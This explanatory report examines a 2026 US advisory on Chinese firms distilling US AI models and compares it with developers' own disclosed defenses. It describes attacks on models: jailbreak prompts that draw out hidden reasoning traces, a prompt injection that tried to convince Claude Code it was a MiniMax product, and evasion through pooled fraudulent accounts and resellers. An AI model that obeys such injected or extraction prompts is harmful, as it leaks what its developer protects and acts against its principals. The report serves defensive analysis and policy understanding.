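# The 2026 US advisory on AI distillation: what it asks of developers, and how that compares with their own defenses

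## What is distillation, and why did US agencies issue an advisory about it?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs, usually the stronger one, is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but US developers' terms of use generally forbid competitors from distilling them. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models at industrial scale despite those terms, and published advice to US developers on how to defend themselves.

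### How one model learns from another

A developer might ask the teacher model what twelve pens cost if three cost $2. The teacher answers "$8", and the developer stores the question and answer as a pair. During training, the student model receives the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, and companies measure and bill model use in tokens. The training software then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the teacher's answer slightly more probable. In symbols, it lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token. One pair has almost no effect, but the student can learn much of a skill such as programming from hundreds of thousands of pairs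 chosen to cover it.

Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so it bypasses the defenses that US companies spend heavily on to prevent weight theft, as the Washington think tank CNAS points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A company that distills its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities and activations as well as its text, while an outsider usually gets only the text, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

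Companies distill their own models mostly to save money and time. A small student model that keeps most of a large model's skill is cheaper to run, answers faster and may fit on a phone. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. The advisory is about unauthorized distillation, which the teacher model's developer has forbidden. The three agencies call it "malicious" and industry papers call it "adversarial", but the training step is the same as in authorized distillation.

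Many current models write out their working before giving a final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For the pens, it might be "twelve pens make four groups of three, each group costs $2, and four times two is eight." A student trained only on the answer "$8" has very little to imitate, and many wrong methods would fit it, such as subtracting 4 from 12. The trace gives the student a couple of dozen tokens to imitate, each a short step from the last, and rules out the subtraction method. The method the student learns is then more likely to work when the price changes to three for $5.

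Traces are also expensive to produce by other means. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), Sunny Cheung's study of Chinese technical papers from 2024 to 2026, calls step-by-step reasoning the costliest capability to build and the one where US laboratories lead most clearly. Many US developers therefore hide the full trace from users, and distillers try to extract it.

A teacher model can also help train a student model without answering its questions. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade a student's attempts so that training can reward the good ones. When the teacher grades, its output is a score or critique, which doesn't look like a copied answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that all these methods also have innocent uses, so it is often impossible to tell from the content of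 a request what the customer intends to do with the reply.

### From the White House memorandum to the advisory

Anthropic and OpenAI had both accused Chinese companies by name in February 2026. On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, blamed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, but named no company, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) noted. The memorandum also concedes, though later accounts tend to omit this, that models built this way do not match the full performance of the original. They appear to match it on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost.

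Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments in NSTM-4. The government would tell US AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The September advisory addresses the first three. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published it as AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026, title shortened). It names companies, describes their methods, and recommends that US developers detect such campaigns, alter the answers that suspects receive, and share intelligence. The recommendations are not binding. The trade publication SecureWorld, in *U.S. Agencies Call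 Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the advisory as the operational companion to NSTM-4, which the advisory cites.

The day before Kratsios issued the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee separately advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

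### The accusation

NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from US models, through millions of requests, since at least late 2024. They say the teacher models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The agencies give unusual detail for a public document, matching particular teachers to particular students, such as Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to the earlier Kimi K2. They also make the much broader claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

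CNAS gives figures that help put "billions of tokens" in context. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 learned from about 6.4 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good solutions. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Divided evenly among the three companies that Anthropic named, that is 8 to 21 times R1's set for each. CNAS writes "orders of magnitude", which overstates the difference. A few billion tokens would be plenty for fine-tuning, where a model gains much of its reasoning skill, though they would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of words of ordinary text that a large model is trained on first.

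The agencies describe several routes of access in use at once. The most direct is the application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services offer many of the same models from their own infrastructure. Aggregators sell access to many developers' models through one interface, and the agencies say some remove information about the user.

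Transfer stations are gray-market resellers that pass customers' requests to a US model and hide where the requests come from. US developers do not offer their leading models in China, so there is also demand from people who have no interest in training a model. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found sellers in the wider gray market offering 70 to 90 percent off subscription prices. The reseller can read every prompt and answer, and Okta cites reporting that selling this material is an important second source of income. A distiller can therefore use a transfer station to hide its own requests or buy other customers' prompts and answers from it, but most of the traffic may come from programmers who wanted a cheap assistant. A developer that identifies a transfer station has found a breach of its terms, but not necessarily distillation.

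In an account pool, an operator similarly spreads its use across many accounts so that no single account shows the full volume. The agencies say the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, which also cut their costs.

They single out four techniques as missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of measures against them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* gives the list:

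- exploiting premium subscriptions, which SecureWorld groups with evading regional restrictions
- routing all requests through one central system
- automatically removing identifying metadata from requests
- systematically managing quotas and costs

The agencies take the four practices as signs of "significant organizational investment", in a passage quoted in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026). That reading is fair but limited, because a competent business with a large AI bill would also use central routing and cost control, and CNAS describes application developers using aggregators for those purposes. Stripping metadata and evading regional blocks are harder to explain innocently. That the four are new to the catalogue reflects its focus on attacks against the models themselves more than anyone's intent.

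### The evidence and the Chinese reply

The agencies hedge most heavily in their claim about Beijing, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and they publish no proof of it. SecureWorld calls this an inference rather than a documented finding, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. The agencies may hold classified evidence, but the public document doesn't show whether they do. Whether the government knew makes little difference to a developer deciding how to protect a model, because the requests look the same either way.

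The section on DeepSeek has a more awkward problem with dates. The agencies list twelve US models from which the company allegedly distilled data "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later: all four Claude models, both Gemini models, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek cannot have used any public release of those eight to train the original R1 and V3.

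The agencies do not specify which versions of R1 and V3 they mean, and later versions could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, could have helped to train the May version of R1, and GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2. But the agencies also date the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and three of the models they list came out after that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 the same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Either the dates are wrong or the list also covers later activity.

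Careless drafting would explain all of this, and none of it is evidence that the campaigns did not happen. But it does weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Only the older GPT models on the list existed in time to supply data for V3, so the long list of teacher models supports the argument less than it seems to.

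Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive license. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of authorized distillation covers training on the outputs of such a model. The agencies seem to have listed every US model that Moonshot used as a teacher, whether or not the distillation was authorized.

The "critical core" claim is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Their scale is good evidence that the companies found the data worth having, but it does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from that data. A few months before the advisory, Just Security, which favors sanctions, wrote that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. CNAS, which also favors a hard line, explains that establishing this would require training the same Chinese model twice,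 with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that Chinese companies ran large campaigns against US models in breach of their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported such campaigns separately, though both are alleged victims with a commercial interest.

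Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. In Beijing the next day, the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). Neither reply addressed the specifics, even the mismatched dates in the DeepSeek section, which would have been easy to challenge. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not dispute the claims about individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests.

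The commerce ministry offered more of an argument. In the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, its spokesperson calls distillation a common industry practice, says that US companies have by their own account extensively distilled Chinese models, and accuses Washington of double standards. This comparison overlooks permission, since DeepSeek published R1 under a license that expressly allows others to distill it, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on the outputs of Claude and GPT-5. The charge of double standards has more force when applied to how US developers got their own training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that they are fighting lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations who say the companies trained on their work without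 permission.

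## What does the advisory tell developers to do?

The NSA, CISA and FBI ask US AI companies to take three "immediate actions" against distillation, which are to detect it, alter the answers their models give, and share intelligence. They also recommend eight measures from MITRE ATLAS and several from a taxonomy by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ask companies to report distillation campaigns to the FBI. The immediate actions are specific to distillation, but researchers designed most of the other measures to counter different attacks, and some do very little for a company that sells text.

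### The three immediate actions

The first action is "comprehensive detection and mitigation". NSA, CISA and FBI tell developers to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behavior. This includes comparing each customer's payments with their usage, and looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a whole enterprise. A customer who pays $20 a month but sends requests day and night would stand out. CyberInsider lists further signs from the advisory, such as one account being used from several IP addresses. The agencies' summary of this action covers only detection, so developers have to look elsewhere in the document for what to do about a suspicious account.

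The second action is response alteration. The agencies want developers to "subtly alter" the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are less useful as training data. The options include giving shallower reasoning, using a different but still correct line of reasoning, changing the style, and switching to a weaker model. The developer would not tell the user. The reason is that operators switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them, so an open block does little to stop them. An operator who doesn't notice the alteration keeps paying for worse data.

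The agencies are inconsistent about how sure a developer should be before altering answers. Their executive summary recommends doing so for "suspected" distillation attempts, but CyberInsider and *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) both describe the recommendation as applying to "high-confidence" cases. The higher standard is the safer reading, because a developer can suspect many accounts that turn out to belong to ordinary heavy users.

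The third action is to share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. If an operator sends a third of its requests to Claude directly, a third through a cloud provider and a third through an aggregator, each company sees only a moderately busy customer rather than the whole campaign. SecureWorld reports that the agencies cite, in support, industry disclosures of proxy networks that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once.

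### The measures from MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, sorts the attacks in ATLAS by the attacker's purpose, such as reconnaissance or resource development, and pairs attacks with defenses. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agencies matched the campaigns to ten of these purposes. The advisory recommends query limits, access controls, output obfuscation and red teaming, according to SecureWorld, as well as logging, model hardening, ensembles and limits on released artifacts.

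Many of these defenses suit models that sort inputs into categories, such as spam filters. A spam filter's owner can withhold a lot of detail without spoiling the product, because customers need only a one-word verdict. This is harder with a chatbot, because the text customers pay for is also what a distiller wants.

A query limit caps how many requests a user can send, or how fast. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS, this hinders attackers who try to run up the owner's computing bill or who keep changing an input slightly until the model gets it wrong. It also hinders building a proxy, a copy of the model made from its answers, which is close to distillation. Limits are easy to apply to a chatbot or API, and developers already have them, but attackers can spread their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came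 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant could get through in a few weeks. Some of the accounts were probably much busier, but a limit low enough to stop the average one would also stop many paying customers.

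Controlling access to production models means requiring users to identify themselves before they can use a live model, then checking that they follow the rules. PromptRiskDB lists the measure's main target as an attacker with unrestricted API access, who could use it to study the system, prepare other attacks or feed in malicious data. The measure suits a commercial API well because customers already need an account and a means of payment. Stricter identity checks would make each fraudulent account more expensive, but they are weaker against a transfer station whose accounts belong to real people with valid documents. When a customer comes through a cloud provider or aggregator, the developer also depends on that company's checks.

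Logging means recording what users send and what the model returns. In ATLAS, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, logging is meant to help identify whether sensitive data has left the system. Developers can add it to a chatbot or API without changing the product, and most of the detection the agencies ask for is impossible without it. But a log contains only what reaches the developer. If an aggregator has removed the information about the end user, the developer can still compare the prompts but can't tell whose they are. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no record of their requests.

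Output obfuscation means giving users less exact outputs. PromptRiskDB lists four methods: showing fewer results, using broader categories, rounding numbers, and randomized smoothing, which means classifying many slightly altered copies of an input and returning the most common verdict. Rounding helps protect a spam filter, for example, because an attacker can use exact probabilities to reconstruct it. Suppose the filter computes the probability of spam as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x lists how often each of 1,000 words appears in a message, w holds a weight for each word, and b is a constant. Then ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each exact probability gives the attacker one linear equation in 1,001 unknowns. With 1,001 well-chosen messages, the attacker can solve for all the weights and the constant. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", each answer reveals far less, so the attacker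 needs many more answers.

A distiller needs only the text, and none of the four methods applies directly to a written answer. A developer can withhold token probabilities and hide the reasoning trace, but any further obfuscation means making the text itself worse, which is the same as response alteration. This would harm every customer if applied to everyone.

In red teaming, a developer's own staff or hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The method suits chatbots because testers can use the same access as customers. SecureWorld reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek of prompting models to narrate their reasoning step by step, despite restrictions on revealing it. Testers can try the same prompts. They could also run a mock distillation campaign through a pool of accounts to see how long the developer takes to notice.

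Model hardening means making a model robust to adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes. An example is a spam message with a few odd spellings that get it past the filter. A copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response center, gives two examples of hardening: adversarial training, which means training the model on such inputs, and "network distillation". In network distillation, which is a defense despite its name, the owner trains a new version of the model on the old version's probabilities, so that small changes in the input affect it less. Hardening does little against most distillation, because the distiller asks ordinary questions and wants correct answers. It may help when a prompt tricks the model into revealing its reasoning trace.

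An ensemble is a group of models that produce an answer together. Of the eight measures, it is the least suited to preventing distillation. Security systems again use ensembles to resist adversarial inputs, because a message that gets past one spam filter may not get past three. Combining several long written answers is harder than taking a vote, and running several large models for every request multiplies the cost. The combined answer may also be better than any one model's, which would give the distiller better training data.

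Limiting released artifacts means withholding weights, training data and technical details. This makes it harder for an attacker to develop an attack on a private copy of the model and then use it on the live one. A chatbot's customers lose nothing from these limits, but developers already keep the weights of their leading models secret, and distillation works without access to the weights. Withholding weights would have prevented the use of GPT-oss-20b, one of the teacher models the agencies list, but OpenAI chose to publish that model.

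### The measures from NIST, and reports to the FBI

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes voluntary guidance that classifies attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce the damage (NIST, 2025). It first issued the guidance in January 2024 and later revised it, updating the section on generative AI. The measures relevant here are differential privacy, interventions in training, and prompt formatting.

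Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record in a model's training data. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S). With ε = 0.1, including one patient's file makes any result at most about 11 percent more likely. The model's owner usually achieves this by adding random noise during training. Differential privacy was a response to attacks that reconstruct private records or test whether a particular person's data is in the training set.

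OffSeq's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says the agencies recommend adding calibrated noise to outputs to prevent the extraction of sensitive training data. But a distiller wants the model's skills, which differential privacy does not protect. A model's ability to solve equations comes from many training records, and removing any one record barely changes it. The model can therefore satisfy the formula above and still teach a student model algebra. Adding enough noise to the answers to prevent this would also keep customers from getting correct solutions.

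Developers use training interventions to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its restrictions. They can also train a model to be less willing to write out its hidden reasoning. They can't easily train it to refuse distillation in general, because most distillation requests look ordinary.

Prompt formatting separates the developer's instructions from text from users or documents, so the model is less likely to obey commands hidden in that text. This defense against prompt injection suits chatbots and APIs well. It also applies directly here, because NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product. But MiniMax could have collected the code Claude Code wrote without those injections.

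Lastly, the agencies ask companies to report campaigns to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A report could help the FBI connect cases from several companies. The information reaches other developers only if the FBI passes it on. In NSTM-4, the White House promised that the government would share such information.

### Which tactics the measures work against

The recommendations are strongest against fraudulent accounts and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and weaker against the routing and quality checks that make the campaigns resilient.

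| Tactic | Measures that work against it, at least partly |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts and account pools | Detection, access control, logging |
| Premium subscriptions bought in bulk | Comparison of payment with usage, query limits |
| Transfer stations and evasion of regional restrictions | Access control, detection, sharing |
| Jailbreaks that extract reasoning | Red teaming, model hardening, interventions in training, hidden reasoning traces |
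| Prompt injection | Prompt formatting, interventions in training, red teaming |
| Central routing with automatic switching after a block | Sharing, response alteration |
| Removal of identifying metadata | Sharing with aggregators and cloud providers |
| Management of quotas and costs | None directly |
| Quality checks that detect altered answers | None, beyond keeping the alteration subtle and secret |
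| Rapid switching to newly released models | None directly |

Ensembles, differential privacy and limits on released artifacts are missing from the table because they do not help materially against any of these tactics.

An operator that manages quotas and costs sends each request by the cheapest route that still has capacity. Its software plans for query limits and switches to another account when one reaches its limit. Developers could make bulk collection more expensive by changing their prices, for instance by ending flat-rate subscriptions for the heaviest users, but the advisory's recommendations don't include pricing.

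Quality checks are a particular problem for response alteration. An operator can send the same difficult question through several accounts, compare the answers, and drop any account whose answers get worse. The agencies describe these checks in the advisory and recommend making the changes hard to notice. But a change too small for the operator to measure may also be too small to hurt the student model.

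Another difficulty is how quickly distillers can move to a new model. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. A developer can still use what it knows about suspicious accounts, but it has little record of how ordinary customers use a day-old model. The agencies treat the episode as evidence of preparation and recommend no specific measures for launches, such as opening a new model to long-standing customers first.

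The measures also miss a distiller that buys other customers' conversations from a transfer station. The developer can close the station's accounts, but it cannot recover answers already sold, and altering future answers would mostly hurt the programmers who use the station.

### What the advisory leaves open

The agencies set no thresholds for how much usage is too much for a given subscription, or for what probability of distillation counts as high confidence. One developer could alter answers at a 60 percent probability and another could wait for 99 percent, and both could reasonably claim to be following the advice. Some of this vagueness is justified, because distillers could keep their accounts just below any published number, but it leaves smaller developers without a starting point.

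The advisory also doesn't rank its recommendations, beyond choosing three actions to do immediately. It lists ensembles alongside access control, although a developer could skip ensembles without weakening its defense against distillation. MITRE pairs attacks with defenses, so the agencies may have carried over the defenses for each attack they identified. PromptRiskDB gives a better idea of where to begin, because it shows logging, output obfuscation and query limits on the same page as a case study of distillation campaigns. Even with both sources, a developer has no rule for choosing between closing an account and altering the answers it receives. Closing the account stops distillation through it but alerts the operator, while altered answers work only until the operator notices.

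The agencies also don't estimate costs. Developers would have to store and analyze more records, check more identities, and pay staff to review doubtful cases. They would also lose customers whose answers they had weakened by mistake. These costs are hard to compare with the benefits because the agencies offer no measure of success. The number of banned accounts is a poor measure, since it can rise because detection has improved or because distillers have opened more accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published a month after the advisory, uses the amount of data that distillers harvest, and reports early evidence suggesting a reduction of about 90 to 99 percent. This is a better measure, though a developer can't directly count what an undetected distiller takes. Measuring the data's value to a student model would be better still, but much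 harder.

Information sharing is the least developed recommendation. In its announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, NSA calls for collaboration among cloud providers, aggregators and infrastructure companies. Yet the agencies address the three immediate actions to AI companies, which cannot make an aggregator hand over its customer records. SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say who would organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would need.

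## What defenses had AI companies disclosed before the advisory?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented publicly on their defenses against distillation well before the advisory. OpenAI and Google described campaigns against their models on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February. xAI, the developer of Grok, had published a single sentence on the subject. Some of the defenses were already in use, and others were promised. Nearly all this information comes from the companies themselves, which want to look well protected but also have good reason to keep the details from distillers. None of these disclosures included a detection rate or a rate of false positives, meaning ordinary customers wrongly marked as distillers.

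### Anthropic

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges through the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the 16 million exchanges, so dividing the total evenly among the three laboratories greatly overstates how much it collected. If its exchanges were about as long as the others', Nathan Lambert's estimate for all 16 million implies that DeepSeek collected between one and four billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning set, although Anthropic may not have seen everything DeepSeek did.

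Use per account also varied widely around the overall average of under 700 exchanges. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which works out to more than 3,000 exchanges each. A limit on use per account would have hampered Moonshot much more than a distiller hidden in a large reseller's network. Anthropic describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

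Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence, mainly from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (technical information sent with a prompt). DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. This is good evidence that a developer can uncover a campaign from its logs, although these distillers left many identifying details in them.

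Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had identified the accounts by then, or whether it left any open to watch them. Watching a campaign can reveal what the distiller wants and which other accounts belong to it, but the distiller keeps collecting data in the meantime.

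Three of the defenses that Anthropic listed were in use by February:

- **Detection.** Anthropic had built several classifiers, automatic systems that sort requests or accounts into suspect and ordinary. Some looked for prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Other tools looked for large numbers of accounts acting together.
- **Account checks.** It had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it calls the routes that distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.
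- **Sharing.** It was giving technical indicators of distillation to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities".

Anthropic promised safeguards, still in development, that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not say how these would work or when they would be ready, and it announced further measures only in October, after the advisory.

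Anthropic also restricts who can become a customer. It does not sell access to Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the restriction to cover ownership as well as location, so a company in Singapore, for example, is ineligible if a Chinese parent owns more than half of it.

The ownership rule lets Anthropic close a subsidiary's account without proving distillation. But Anthropic can apply the rule only if it knows who the customer is, which transfer stations are meant to hide. NSA, CISA and FBI date MiniMax's and Alibaba's distillation of Claude to late 2025, when the rule was already in force. Both companies have their headquarters in China, so the older regional ban also covered them.

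### OpenAI

OpenAI made its disclosure in a memo that it sent to the House Select Committee on China and released to the public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Press reports on the memo mostly describe how distillers gained access to its models. In a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI says that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", and that the employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically. FDD adds that DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers.

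Mahmood's testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), describes more of the memo. OpenAI had seen activity consistent with distillation from several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and had also reported attacks from Russia. Distillers also used OpenAI's models to filter training data and to grade a student model's work, and Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude for grading. Hiding the reasoning trace offers little protection against these uses, because the distiller wants a score or a verdict.

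The best-documented defense OpenAI used was banning accounts. It worked with Microsoft to ban those it suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies they investigated, according to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*. The investigation was already public in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the two companies were investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to train its reasoning model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, predicted that leading US companies would take steps against distillation within months.

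Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so some GPT users appear in Microsoft's customer records and not in OpenAI's. The companies could compare the two sets of records, as the agencies now ask developers and cloud providers to do. OpenAI and Microsoft were unusually well placed to try this because they were close commercial partners with a shared interest in the model. Rival developers have less reason to trust each other with customer records.

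OpenAI also restricted access. It cut off API traffic from China in July 2024, and in April 2025 it began asking organizations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they could use some of its most advanced models.

The bans and restrictions did not end the problem. A year after the first investigation, OpenAI told Congress that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The defenses still had some value, because DeepSeek's staff would probably not have used routers and resellers if they could have opened ordinary accounts, and every intermediary adds cost and a chance of exposure. But nobody has published figures showing how much data the restrictions kept from DeepSeek.

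In its memo, OpenAI recommended that the government work with industry on norms and best practices for defending against distillation. Two months later, the White House promised much the same in NSTM-4.

### Google

The same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The distiller wanted Gemini's reasoning traces, which Google normally summarizes before users see them. In one instruction, it told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's input. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google concluded that the distiller wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A Korean trace, for example, is more useful than an English one for teaching a student model to reason in Korean.

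Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the internal traces. Android Authority reports that Google also blocked the associated accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Google counted over 100,000 prompts but doesn't say how many got through before its systems reacted, or what the answers contained. The case therefore shows that detection worked at some point, but not how early.

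The campaign was also small, of the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude and less than a hundredth of MiniMax's 13 million. Google's success with it is weak evidence that the company could handle a campaign on MiniMax's scale, spread across thousands of accounts.

Google lists "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance" among its measures against distillation. Of the companies' disclosures, this came closest to the response alteration that the agencies would recommend in September. But the phrase is ambiguous. Google might be changing the answers it gives to suspected distillers, or it might mean only that a student model learns less from a summary of the reasoning than from the full trace. Google gives no test results, and doesn't say which accounts the defenses affect or whether it tells the account owners.

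In its section on distillation, Google's report names no company or country behind the 100,000 prompts. It attributes such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, so a defense built only around Chinese laboratories would miss some of them. Later accounts have made the report sound more like Anthropic's than it is. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes all three companies' reports as covering attacks by Chinese firms, and Mahmood does much the same.

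### xAI

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) says that it implements "security measures against the large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces" because traces allow others to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. xAI (2026) repeats the sentence almost word for word in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of June 2026. The wording implies that the measures are in use, but xAI doesn't explain what they are. It describes filters on what users ask, but those are for requests about weapons and similar dangers.

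xAI names no attacker in the 2025 framework's passage on distillation, so the passage doesn't support Mahmood, who cites the framework as evidence that xAI, too, has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. The passage mentions DeepSeek only in a footnote, which cites the company's R1 paper to show that traces are effective training data.

The agencies say that Moonshot distilled Grok Code Fast-1, which xAI released about a week after publishing the 2025 framework. If they are right, the measures did not prevent the distillation. Moonshot may still not have obtained the full traces, which are all that xAI said it was protecting.

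In its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI has pointed to xAI's use of OpenAI outputs, according to ChannelNews. The advisory does not cover distillation between US companies, though a developer's classifiers would have to deal with it too.

### Showing a summary in place of the reasoning

The one defense most of these companies share is withholding the full reasoning trace from users. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as typical of companies that offer reasoning models. OpenAI has done it since releasing o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

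Suppose a programmer asks why an application crashes once every few years. The model might write 3,000 tokens of reasoning in which it rules out a memory problem, tests two ideas about the input, and finally finds that the code mishandles 29 February. The AI developer's system then condenses this reasoning, typically with another model, and the programmer sees something like "Checked memory use and input format, then found an error in how the code handles leap years", followed by the corrected code. Most customers can follow what happened from the summary, but a distiller gets about twenty tokens of reasoning instead of 3,000, without the false starts and checks that a student model would benefit most from imitating.

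When the reasoning is summarized, a programmer who doubts the answer can't inspect the step where it may have gone wrong, and a researcher can't study how the model reasons. But summarizing affects everyone equally, so the developer doesn't have to decide who is a distiller, and nobody receives a worse final answer because they were mistaken for one.

The protection also depends on when a company introduced it. Anthropic returned the full reasoning trace from Claude 3.7, which the agencies list among the models DeepSeek distilled, so API customers could collect that reasoning without any trick. Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025.

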